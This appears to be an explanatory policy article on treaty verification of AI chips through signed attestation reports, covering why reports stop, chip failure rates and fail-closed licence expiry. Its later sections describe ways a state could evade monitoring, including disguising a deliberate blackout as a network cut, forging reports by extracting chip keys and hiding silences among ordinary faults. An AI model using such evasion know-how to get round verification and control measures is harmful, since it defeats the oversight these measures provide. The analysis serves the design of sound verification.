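# When a monitored AI chip stops reporting: how a treaty should treat lost attestation

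## What a chip's compliance report shows and what its absence leaves unknown

AI chips are processors built for the large calculations that train and run artificial intelligence systems. Training the most capable systems takes thousands of these chips, usually housed in data centres, and only a few firms can make them. Researchers who want states to limit dangerous AI development have proposed treaties that would control the chips. Under some of these proposals, each chip would regularly send another state or an international organisation a signed electronic report showing that it complies with the treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which include verification built into the chip.

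Such a treaty also needs a rule for when reports stop. A cut cable, a crashed server or a government hiding a forbidden training run can all stop them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should trigger a response to a violation and how the parties should settle disputes. When a report is missing, the parties face both questions before anyone knows whether a violation took place.

### How attestation works

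An attestation is a cryptographically signed statement from a chip about its identity, software, state or use. The monitoring body (the organisation or states that receive the reports under the treaty) uses attestations to check a chip in a building it may never enter.

At the factory, the manufacturer places a secret number, the private key, inside the chip, where the owner should not be able to read or copy it. Anyone can use a matching public key to check a signature made with the private key, and a certificate from the manufacturer links that public key to that chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes this arrangement in the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company NVIDIA. NVIDIA fuses the keys into the chip during manufacture, and the chip checks at start-up that its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, carries a valid signature.

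When a report is due, the monitoring body sends the chip a nonce, a fresh, unpredictable number that the chip must include in its answer. Without the nonce, an operator could save one good report in January and send copies of it all year. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues explain in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a general description of attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force, that a matching nonce proves the device signed its answer after the checker generated the number. The measurements inside the answer may still be older than the signature. Birkholz and colleagues also describe two alternatives, a trustworthy clock in the device and a number that a central source periodically sends to many devices at once. The shared number would suit a large data centre because the monitoring body would not have to track a separate nonce for every chip.

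The chip then takes measurements of itself. In NVIDIA's commercial monitoring service, according to NVIDIA, these establish whether the chip is genuine and whether anyone has altered its configuration. A treaty would probably require more information. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the amount of computation a chip has performed, the other chips it is connected to, and its location. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes signed workload certificates, which would confirm that a given AI model came from particular code and data. Checking a chip's state does not by itself show how the chip is used, because a chip with approved firmware can still run a forbidden calculation unless that firmware prevents or records it.

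The chip signs the measurement together with the nonce and sends both back. The monitoring body checks the signature against the chip's certificate, the nonce against the one it sent, and the measurement against a list of approved values. It also checks whether the certificate itself is valid, expired, invalid or revoked, the statuses given in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* documentation. It then records the result and when the next report is due.

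Setting a due time for each report turns a one-off check into ongoing monitoring. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence, so whoever relies on the evidence has to decide how old it may become. A treaty would make that decision by requiring scheduled reports, which are attestations a chip must send at fixed intervals to show continued compliance. If each report describes only the moment of measurement, even an unbroken series of hourly reports leaves an hour between observations. But if the chip keeps a protected running count of its operations, the next report can also cover that interval.

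### Breaches, bad signatures, late reports and missing reports

Four different events can follow when a report falls due, and it is easy to run them together.

A valid report, with a correct signature and nonce, may show something the treaty forbids, such as unapproved firmware or a larger cluster of chips than the state declared. The monitoring body then has evidence of a violation, and any dispute will be about what the evidence means, how serious the violation is or who was responsible.

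A report may also arrive with a signature that fails the check. Tampering could cause this, but so could an ordinary software problem. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* treats a failed certificate check as a fault that the user may need to fix by reinstalling NVIDIA's software or trying a different driver version, and should report if it continues. If a nonce does not match, the guide recommends running the check again. Treaty inspectors would be more suspicious, but they would at least have a message to examine. The treaty should also state that an unverifiable message does not count as a scheduled report, because otherwise a state could avoid the rules on missing reports by sending meaningless data on time.

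A late report is valid but arrives after its due time, and a long delay can cause the nonce to expire. The delay may have nothing to do with the chip or the country that hosts it. Intel runs a checking service that passes evidence about NVIDIA chips to NVIDIA's servers, and Intel warns in its documentation that customers will receive no attestation result if those servers are unavailable. In a treaty, the equivalent of such an outage would be a breakdown at the monitoring body, and penalising the monitored state for that would be hard to justify.

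The remaining case is silence, which means the absence of a due report, whatever the cause. A blackout is a silence that the monitored state causes on purpose. When a report does not arrive on time, the monitoring body cannot tell whether it is late or will never come, so a late report counts as a silence until it arrives. The rules discussed below apply to late and missing reports. Forgery is a different problem because it leaves no visible gap in the record. A state might forge reports by, for example, extracting a chip's private key, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies as the main security issue for remote location checks.

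### A silent data centre and three default rules

Suppose a treaty requires each of the 10,000 monitored chips in a data centre to report every hour. At 10 p.m. on a Friday, none of the reports arrives.

When the reports stop, the monitoring body still has some information about the site. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalent chips draw about 10 megawatts, which is also roughly the size above which satellites can reliably identify a data centre. Outside measurements of heat or electricity might show that the machines are still running, but not what they are doing. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

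If the reports resume at 10 a.m. on Monday, each chip has been silent for 60 hours, and the gap amounts to 600,000 chip-hours (the number of silent chips multiplied by the hours each is silent). How serious that is depends on what the treaty forbids. If each chip can sustain about 400 trillion operations per second, a plausible rate for an H100 during training, the site could perform around 9 × 10²³ operations over the weekend. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared cap the computation in a single training run, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. One silent weekend would supply almost enough computation to reach the lowest cap and about a thousandth of what is needed to reach the highest. These are rough figures, and newer chips would do more in the same time.

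A default rule sets what the treaty assumes or does when a chip stops reporting, before anyone knows why. It determines who must prove what, and what happens to the chips in the meantime. Ordinary computer security already has such a default. Birkholz and colleagues write that the party relying on attestation does not, by default, believe that a device is compliant, and that an operator can give an unattested system reduced access, take it out of service or flag it for repair. A bank can refuse to deal with an unverified computer with little harm to anyone. The stakes are higher between states, and declining to assume that a data centre complies is very different from concluding that its government has broken a treaty.

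Under fail-closed shutdown, a chip stops working if it cannot report or renew its operating licence. The licence is a signed permission that expires, and without it the chip will not run or will run only in a restricted mode. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which a chip slows itself down when it stops receiving regular signed confirmations of compliance from the monitoring side. If the licences in the example expire at midnight, all 10,000 chips stop or slow down two hours after the first missed report. The state must restore the reports before it can use its chips again, and the monitoring body does not have to prove anything. An honest state with a broken network connection therefore loses as many working hours as a dishonest one.

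Under a presumed violation, the chips keep running, but silence counts as a breach unless the monitored state shows otherwise. Baker and colleagues mention two forms of this rule for a state that refuses to cooperate with verification. The treaty could presume that the refusal indicates a substantive violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or it could define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. In the case of the Friday silence, the procedural form would only hold the state responsible for failing to deliver the reports, while the substantive form would treat the state as having used the chips for forbidden work until it produced convincing evidence of what they had done over the weekend.

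A grace period is a fixed time in which the state may repair or explain a silent chip before consequences follow. If it lasts 72 hours, the data centre that resumes reporting on Monday morning has 12 hours to spare. During the grace period, neither side has to prove or disprove a violation, although the treaty could require the state to give notice of the fault and allow an inspection. The drafters would have to decide separately whether the chips may keep running during this time and what happens when it runs out. At that point, the treaty could require a shutdown or presume a violation. For ambiguous findings in general, Baker and colleagues list several intermediate steps, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation to a temporary pause of the computing cluster.

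### How ready the technology is

Chip attestation is already a commercial product. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported the general release of NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, in May 2026. The service checks the integrity of a customer's chips daily or on demand and returns a pass or a fail. It monitors three generations of NVIDIA chips, but attestation works only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

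This system falls short of treaty monitoring. NVIDIA presents the software as optional, and the results go to the customer who runs the chips. The program that collects the data makes no changes to the host computer, so a missed check does not by itself stop a chip. NVIDIA also operates the server that checks the evidence, which a rival government would have reason to reject.

A treaty system would have to withstand a state that controls the building, employs the engineers and can take the chips apart. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative. He rated attestation tied to a renewable licence as near-term if it builds on existing commercial features, but as still needing research and development if it has to resist a determined state. In 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that the relevant security features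 in current and next-generation AI chips were unlikely to be robust, partly because individual researchers with small budgets had repeatedly broken the protections of leading companies. They thought a fix might require replacing millions of chips.

Estimates suggest that a treaty-grade system is several years away. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, classed rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable with today's means and verifiable after five years of serious effort. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a dedicated, auditable processor that would watch each AI chip from inside a protective enclosure. They estimate that manufacturers would need 1 to 4 years to add it to all leading chip designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones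 in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of active work. AI tools may well speed up the design stage, but they would probably shorten the replacement stage less, because it depends on how quickly data centres install new chips. Firmware updates and add-on parts would be faster to deploy, though Petrie and Aarne expect them to be easier to attack or detach in some respects.

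Industry statements conflict even on the simpler task of tracking a chip's location. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require safeguards against smuggling advanced AI chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled NVIDIA representatives saying privately that they could implement the bill's tracking measures. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had publicly called the same measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster's account is plausible given what NVIDIA already sells, but a system good enough to catch smugglers might still fail against a government.

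No treaty that monitors AI chips is in force, and the three default rules are proposals or adaptations of proposals. Ansari described international schemes for governing computing power as conceptual or in early negotiation. The most recent agreements between the United States and China are much more modest than these schemes. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported in September that the two governments would create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that the two presidents had made a statement on human involvement in military decisions, but neither side had explained how to put it into practice. The Chip Security Act would be a national export law and would not bind other governments. Congress was still negotiating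 it as part of the annual defence bill in mid-November 2026, according to Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

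## Why reports stop: faults, outages and deliberate silence

A report passes from the chip through its server and a network to a checking service, and a failure at any of these points causes a missing report. A failed check has the same effect if the treaty counts unverifiable messages as missing.

Some failures stop the chip from computing as well as reporting. A dead chip cannot take part in a forbidden training run, so the monitoring body loses little when its reports stop, as long as the chip really is dead. Other failures stop only the reports and leave a working chip unmonitored. Data centre operators have published much more about the first kind, because those failures interrupt their work.

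### Failures that stop a chip computing

Delta is a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip). Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) analysed its logs from January 2022 to May 2024 in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*. They judged the most vulnerable part of the GPU to be the GPU System Processor, a small on-chip processor that takes over management tasks from the server. When this processor stopped responding, the GPU almost always became unusable until staff reset it or restarted the server. One such incident put a server out of service for 23 hours. A GPU in this state probably could not report. According to Intel, the GPU's driver (the server software that controls the chip) provides the evidence for an attestation, and the driver relies on the GPU System Processor to communicate with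 the GPU.

Memory is another common point of failure. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) classifies 678 interruptions of a training job on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta. Faults in the GPUs' main memory caused 155 of them. Another 122 came from devices attached through PCIe, the standard connection inside a server, partly because a firmware bug made storage drives read-only. PCIe faults had been negligible in the previous version of the job, so past failure rates may not reliably predict future ones, even at the same company. Many of the 678 interruptions would not have stopped a chip from reporting for long. For example, a memory error can ruin a calculation on a chip that is able to sign a report a minute later.

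A fault in the host server can stop every chip inside it from reporting, often eight at once. Meta's list includes 39 faults in the core of the operating system and 38 system reboots. Operators also take servers down on purpose. Host maintenance caused 42 of Meta's interruptions. On Delta, staff let running jobs finish before they restart a server, and the process can take up to 48 hours. A bad software update can affect far more than one server. Dell's *PowerEdge* support notice describes an NVIDIA driver version that made L4, L40 and L40S GPUs drop offline during use. A power cut can stop a whole building. During the Delta study, a tornado disrupted the electricity supply and caused a system-wide outage.

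### Failures that stop only the report

A chip can stop reporting while it keeps working, because its reports and its training data may travel over different networks. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs with one network for exchanging training data, another for storage and a third for management. If a treaty's reports travelled over the management network, a fault there could stop all 504 chips from reporting without slowing the training run. Cutting the data centre's outside connection would also stop the reports without slowing any job whose data were already in the building.

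Individual network parts rarely fail. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives figures from the Chinese company Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switch fail each month, and 0.051% of those switches suffer a critical error or crash. Because one switch can serve a whole rack of servers, Alibaba connects each server to two. A treaty could require a similar backup path for reports.

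The monitoring software can also have gaps. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some optional measurements could disappear for days in a cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. If a treaty had required one of these measurements in every report, the reports would have been incomplete until the measurement returned.

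A chip can fail attestation because a certificate has expired. In a sample attestation result that Intel published in June 2026, the GPU's own certificate runs until the year 9999, but the certificates for the approved firmware and driver values expire in October and December 2027. If nobody renewed them, every chip running those versions would start failing its check on the same day, even with no hardware fault. NVIDIA advises users to update to a newer version if this happens, and to find a replacement if the device's own certificate has expired. Updating can also cause a failure if the service has no approved values for the new version.

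A wrong clock can cause similar trouble. Petrie and Aarne list a reliable real-time clock among the requirements for their proposed monitoring processor, since some rules depend on time. If the clock drifted, the chip might send its report late or stamp it with a time that the monitoring body rejects. It might also treat a valid operating licence as expired and stop computing.

More chips depend on the checking service than on any other link. NVIDIA's status page lists three services, which check the evidence, supply the approved values and confirm that certificates are still valid. Customers can run the evidence check on their own machines, but Intel notes that the local software still needs the other two services from NVIDIA, so a data centre with no outside connection could not complete the check in the usual way. Administrative changes can also disrupt the check. NVIDIA announced that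 its attestation services would require an access key from 15 August 2025, and Intel warns that requests without one may be throttled or disrupted. A treaty would need much firmer guarantees than NVIDIA (2025) gives for the free research version of these services, which it offers "as-is" and outside its support contracts.

Phala, a company that rents out confidential virtual machines (software computers whose contents the host cannot read), reported an attestation outage that affected every such machine on one of its hosts. After a network failure, the program that produces attestation evidence could not obtain certificate data from another server, and the company's monitoring raised no alarm. NVIDIA's cloud has had comparable problems. Pingoru's *NVIDIA NGC Outage History* lists 14 outages between July 2025 and April 2026. None of the notices mentions the attestation service, but three concern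 only the reporting of logs or measurements. The longest of these three lasted 9 hours and 41 minutes on 30 and 31 October 2025 and affected all regions at once.

Whether a chip keeps computing after tampering depends on how its tamper sensors are designed. Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when it detects an intrusion. In another of their designs, the chip derives its secret key from the physical properties of the enclosure, so damaging the enclosure destroys the key. The chip can then no longer sign reports, but it can still compute unless it needs the key to unlock something essential, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne doubt that locking the firmware would stop a sophisticated opponent, who could use a single unlocked copy on every chip. They also want false alarms to be rare. Under either design, a false alarm could permanently stop an honest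 operator's chip from reporting.

### How often AI chips fail

The best-known failure figure, now mainly of historical interest, comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. Lablup recounts that the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about 17 per 100 chips a year. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses almost the same rate, one H100 failure per 50,000 hours. Newer and more detailed records give very different numbers, largely because researchers count different events.

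| Fleet | Period | What counted as a failure | Events per 100 chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 run, up to 16,384 GPUs | 54 days | Unexpected interruption of the training run | 17 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, about 32,000 GPUs | About 10 weeks (inferred) | Interruption of the training run | About 10, assuming eight GPUs per server |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 55 days | Recorded failure event, including poor performance | 22 |
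| Cui and colleagues, 848 A40 and A100 GPUs in Delta | 855 days | Server loses its connection to a GPU | 1.6 |
| The same 848 GPUs | 855 days | Error in the GPU System Processor | 108 |

Reported failure rates can differ even within one company. Salpekar and colleagues put the rate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs at one failure every 18 minutes. That is about 29 failures per 100 chips a year, nearly three times the rate in their 32,000-GPU job. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in IBM's AI systems, where many of the faults need repair by the vendor.

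Most of these figures probably overstate how many chips would stop reporting. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recorded about 46,000 failures across 778,135 training jobs in three months, not counting deliberate restarts. The symptom was an unavailable GPU in only 76 of them, and a crash of the server's operating system in another 203. The largest group, almost 20,000 errors in NVIDIA's CUDA software, may include more chips that became unusable. But many of the other failures, such as a full disk, need not prevent a chip from signing a report.

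Faults also cluster on a few bad machines. Over 73 days, three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from large jobs. On Delta, a single GPU produced 99% of the 38,905 recorded memory errors of one type. A chip that repeatedly stops reporting may therefore just be defective.

### The expected number of silent chips

Suppose a treaty covers one million chips, and each year 5% of them develop a fault that stops their reports. That is 50,000 faults a year, or about 137 a day. If the faults are independent, the daily number has a standard deviation of about 12 (the square root of 137), so nearly every day would bring between 100 and 175 new faults. If each repair takes three days, about 410 chips are silent at any moment, and about 3.6 million chip-hours go unreported each year.

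The 5% is an assumption, and the real rate could be several times higher. Lablup's 17 failures include two GPUs that dropped off their servers and two servers that became unreachable, which are the events most likely to end reporting. Four such events in 55 days works out to about 5 per 100 chips a year. But each server holds eight GPUs, so if every GPU in the two unreachable servers stopped reporting, the four events affected 18 chips, or about 24 per 100 a year. Both figures are imprecise because they are based on only four events. Delta's servers were available 99.5% of the time, and at that level 5,000 of the million chips would be out of service at any moment.

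The calculation roughly estimates the monitoring body's normal workload, but it does not give the probability that a silence hides a violation, because that also depends on how often states cheat.

### When one event silences many chips

Lablup's unreachable servers show why it is weak to assume that chips fail independently. When a server crashes, all eight of its chips fail together. At a 5% yearly failure rate, the chance that a particular chip fails in a particular hour is about 1 in 175,000. If faults were independent, the chance that all eight chips would fail in the same hour would be about 1 in 10⁴².

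A single cause can also take down a whole system. Delta's operators reported eight system-wide outages during the 855 days, about one every 15 weeks. Network problems caused three, file system problems two, maintenance two and the tornado one. None resulted from a GPU fault, so no one could have predicted them from GPU failure rates.

A single large outage can cause as many missing reports as months or years of ordinary faults. The data centre in the earlier example had 10,000 chips, only 1% of this fleet, and lost 600,000 chip-hours of reports in one weekend. Ordinary faults across the whole fleet would take two months to produce the same gap. If a failure of the checking service silenced all one million chips for as long as NVIDIA's measurement outage lasted in October 2025, about 9.7 million chip-hours of reports would be lost, equal to 2.7 years of ordinary faults. A treaty that allowed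 each state a fixed number of silences based on the average fault rate would fail in the first big outage, even if no state had violated it.

Common-cause outages are also harder to plan for, because few have been recorded. Eight events on the Delta supercomputer are too few to estimate how often a country's data centres would lose contact, and the mix of causes may differ elsewhere. Software probably causes many of these outages. In ByteDance's records, Sun and colleagues attributed 46% of fault tickets to software, 41% to hardware and 13% to the building or its environment. Operators tend to install the same software on many machines, so one faulty version can stop all of them from reporting.

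### Telling an outage from a blackout

The number and location of the silent chips usually narrow down the cause. Sun and colleagues predict GPU failures by comparing each GPU with the others running the same task on the same server, which helps to separate a fault in one GPU from a change that affects the whole group. The monitoring body could extend this comparison to racks, buildings and countries, and also consider when the chips went silent and how much electricity the site uses.

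| Cause | Chips silent together | Timing | Power draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip fault | One | Irregular, sometimes after a rise in errors | Usually falls for that chip |
| Server fault | All those in one server | Irregular | Usually falls for that server |
| Faulty update | All those with the new version, possibly at many sites | Soon after installation | Falls if the chips crash, continues if only the check fails |
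| Expired certificate | All those that rely on it, possibly in many countries | On a date known in advance | Continues |
| Network cut | A rack, building or region | Sudden | Continues for work that needs no outside connection |
| Checking-service outage | All those that use the service | Sudden | Continues |
| Power loss | A building or region | Sudden | Falls, unless backup power takes over |
| Planned maintenance | Selected servers or a whole site | Scheduled | Usually falls |
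| Tamper response | Those in one enclosure | After an intrusion or a false alarm | Falls if the sensor disables the chip, may continue if it only destroys the key |

Earlier error reports can support the claim that a fault silenced a chip, but their absence is only weak evidence against it. Sun and colleagues' system gave a median warning of 17 to 36 hours, depending on the fault, and caught between a third and four-fifths of the failures in their tests. On Delta, nearly all the errors in the GPU System Processor appeared with no other error before them.

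As Ansari points out, no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting AI training from power draw. Continued power draw also doesn't prove bad intent, since an honest operator with a broken network link would normally want to keep working.

A state that wants chips to stop reporting can cause a real outage, because it controls the cables, the power supply and the staff. From outside, a switch that an engineer turns off on orders looks the same as one that has crashed. The state could also announce maintenance, or wait for a storm to cut the connection and then delay the repair. Other causes are harder to imitate. An outage of the monitoring body's own service would stop reports from chips in several countries, and the monitoring body would know about it directly. An expired certificate would also affect other users, on a date that both sides could look up.

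Imitating scattered chip faults would be a poor way to hide a large training run, because the chips in such a run have to exchange data quickly. In Meta's network, the delay between GPUs in different data centre buildings is 30 times that between GPUs in the same rack. If an operator instead stops a whole cluster's reports and blames a network cut, the chips stay connected to each other and can keep working. A monitoring body looking for hidden training runs should therefore worry more about a silent building than about the same number of silent chips spread across a country. Scattered chips would be more useful for work that divides into small, separate tasks, such as running a trained model.

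A slow build-up of scattered silences could still be hard to spot. If a state silenced 20 extra chips a day in the million-chip fleet, the daily total would rise from about 137 to 157, which could easily be chance. After 90 days, the extra silences would total 1,800, far more than chance would explain if the monitoring body knew the normal rate. But that is an increase of only 15%, and published failure rates differ by much more. The monitoring body would need a long record from the same fleet to notice the change, and even then a new firmware bug could produce the same increase.

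## Shutting down chips that stop reporting

Fail-closed shutdown lets a treaty respond when chips stop reporting, before anyone has established whether the cause was accidental or deliberate. The monitoring body stops renewing the chips' operating licences, and the chips stop working when those licences expire. This limits how much work a state can hide, and nobody has to accuse a government of cheating. The burden falls on honest operators with broken equipment and on every state that depends on others to renew its licences.

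### How a chip's permission runs out

O'Gara and colleagues divide a licensing mechanism into three parts. The licence sets how much work a chip may do, a meter counts that work in units such as clock cycles or energy, and a throttling action slows or stops the chip when it has no valid licence.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as routing data. The block generates a nonce, which the chip's owner passes to the licensing authority. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that nonce. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its usage allowance, which falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the function it controls, and the chip no longer computes correctly. Petrie estimates that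 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. To bypass the licensing, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip powers on. After a power cut, an honest operator would need new licences for every chip, even if the old ones had days left. Petrie's earlier design, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), lets a chip store several licences and start the next when the current one runs out. Stored licences would keep an honest operator's chips running through a long outage, but they would also help a dishonest operator, because the authority could not take them back.

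Another version puts the expiry date on the firmware. It comes from the same 2025 proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) as the dedicated monitoring processor described earlier. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) give an example in which each firmware version lasts three months. Each version contains the treaty's current rules, and a group of states, the approvers, must all sign it. If the owner has not installed a new version when a countdown on the device ends, the device locks down or falls back to more restrictive rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first versions might last only a month, so that developers could fix bugs quickly.

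Firmware expiry alone does not enforce reporting. A chip could stop reporting for most of the three months and keep working, while a chip that had reported as required would lock down if the approvers failed to agree on an update. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the authority could renew a chip's licence only after auditors receive evidence that its recent use complied with the rules. A chip that stopped reporting would then not be renewed, and it would stop working when its licence expired.

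The meter can be a secure clock or a counter of the chip's cycles. Petrie and Aarne warn that with a counter, an operator could secretly leave chips idle and save their allowance for later. They suggest requiring usage reports to reduce this risk.

### How long a licence should last

A silent chip can keep working until its licence expires, so the licence's lifetime limits how much computation a state can hide. If a site has N chips that each perform r operations per second, and licences last T seconds, the site can perform at most N × r × T operations after its last renewal. The table shows this limit for the 10,000-chip data centre from the earlier example, at 400 trillion operations per second for each chip.

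| Licence lifetime | Most operations after the last renewal |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²³ |
| 3 days | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |

These numbers matter most under a strict treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A 90-day licence would let the silent site perform 31 times that many. To keep the site below the limit, its licences would have to last less than about 69 hours, or less than 7 hours if it had 100,000 chips. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, the larger site's licences could last almost 29 days. Three months may be a sensible lifetime for a set of rules, but it is too long to wait before shutting down a silent site unless the limit is very high. A treaty could make licences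 expire much sooner than firmware.

Short licences leave less time for repairs. Petrie recommends that they last long enough for operators to restore communication by another route, for example several days. Frequent renewal also helps. Suppose the 10,000 chips have 48-hour licences and renew them every hour. If the reports stop at 10 p.m. on Friday, the last renewal was at 9 p.m., and the chips run until 9 p.m. on Sunday. An honest operator who restores the connection at 10 a.m. on Monday loses 13 hours of work on each chip, or 130,000 chip-hours in total. NVIDIA's measurement outage of 9 hours and 41 minutes would not have stopped any of the chips.

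In those 48 hours, a dishonest operator could perform about 7 × 10²³ operations, which is below the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. At the 100,000-chip site, the same licence would allow seven times the limit. The largest data centres would therefore get the least time for repairs, although they would lose the most from a shutdown.

### Expiring licences and orders to power off

A chip can be built to stop when its licence expires, whereas an order to power off has to go to the government or the operator and works only if they obey. The first flexHEG report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), explains that its designers prefer expiry because the owner controls what information reaches the device. The owner could block a "stop" message, but if the owner blocks a renewal, the licence expires and the chip stops. Petrie makes the same point about chips in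 unknown places with no internet connection.

Article VII of the draft by Scher and colleagues provides for both remote shutdown and power-off. It covers declared groups of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which the parties would monitor continuously on site. The permitted methods include inspectors, cameras and on-chip mechanisms that would let an Executive Council disable chips if it cannot verify compliance. Under a separate paragraph, if the treaty's technical body judges that current methods cannot give enough assurance, the state must power off the hardware, and inspectors or another approved mechanism must keep checking that it stays off.

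Neither provision requires a finding that the state has cheated or mentions missing reports, though a long silence would clearly leave the council unable to verify compliance. Scher and colleagues do not think remote monitoring would be good enough at first. Until better mechanisms were ready, which they think could take two to five years, chips would need continuous on-site monitoring or would have to stay off.

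The draft's voting rules weaken both provisions against the two most important parties, the United States and China, which would initially make up the council. The council's proactive decisions would require consensus, and either member could veto decisions by the technical body. On a plain reading, neither country could have the other's chips disabled or switched off over its objection.

If the council must agree to disable a chip, a deadlock leaves the chip running. With expiring licences, a deadlock stops the chip, because the council must agree to renew its licence. Article VII lets the council disable chips, so it would work mainly against states that do not sit on the council. For automatic shutdown to apply to the United States and China, a treaty would have to require renewals and specify who must sign them.

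### Hospitals and other civil users

A licence expires in the same way whether the chip was training a forbidden model or helping doctors read scans. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues against remote shutdown partly by listing where the company's processors are used, from CT scanners and DNA sequencers to air-traffic radar.

Much of that list would probably fall outside a treaty. A processor inside a scanner is far below the threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement mechanisms only on specialised AI chips. A hospital is more likely to be harmed by the shutdown of a large data centre that runs a model it relies on. If one data centre lost its licences, the hospital might switch to another. But if the checking service failed for longer than the licences lasted, all the data centres would stop at about the same time.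 Cutting power to a whole building could do further damage because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, it would also stop any important non-AI computers there. They recommend keeping the two kinds of hardware apart.

One way to reduce the harm is to slow chips down when their licences expire. Ansari describes an offline licensing scheme in which chips drop to 1% of their performance, and compares it to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks features of a processor. At that speed, the 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, compared with just under three days at full speed. The slowdown would be very effective against a forbidden training run, but a busy medical service could not operate at 1% of its normal speed.

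The flexHEG reports propose a baseline mode that depends on what the chips are doing. In the first report, a device with an expired licence could still do any work if it belonged to a small cluster with a slow outside connection. Larger clusters could run workloads that authorities had signed as safe, such as a particular model with particular safeguards. If authorities approved most popular models this way, data centres serving ordinary users could operate without a licence, and only developers would need one. Aarne and Petrie also consider dividing chips by use. Chips used for research and development would depend on continuing approval, while those running finished systems, especially critical ones, could always use the baseline mode.

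A baseline mode would answer the hospital objection if it worked, but Aarne and Petrie expect it to be technically very challenging in the first versions of flexHEG, so early chips might not support it. Forcing owners to update the baseline rules would also be hard, so authorities could not reliably fix a security flaw in them. According to Petrie and Aarne, setting the permitted level too high would limit what the treaty could control, and setting it too low would make the baseline almost useless. Approving a model permanently is risky too, since people may discover its dangers only after years of use.

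Scher and colleagues describe a simpler way to separate the two groups of chips. With 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model. A treaty could require data centres that serve the public to use slow network cables, and give their chips longer licences. This would not need a new chip, but inspectors would have to check the cables, and better methods of training over slow connections would weaken the protection.

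### Sabotage by outsiders

Under fail-closed shutdown, someone who cut a data centre's reporting link could stop its computers, rather than just cause a diplomatic problem, as they would if a silence led only to questions. A hostile state outside the treaty, a commercial rival or a criminal group seeking a ransom would have a reason to try. They would not need to break into the data centre or defeat the chips' security, because the chips would shut themselves down after going long enough without a renewal.

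Attacking the licensing authority could do more damage. Petrie notes that if someone permanently destroyed every key that can sign licences, the chips would never run again. He recommends encrypted backups in several locations, specialised hardware to hold the keys and strict control over who can enter the sites. Someone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences. Attackers could also target the security hardware. Petrie and Aarne suggest using monitoring processors from several manufacturers to protect against backdoors, but they acknowledge that one compromised processor might then be enough to sabotage a chip.

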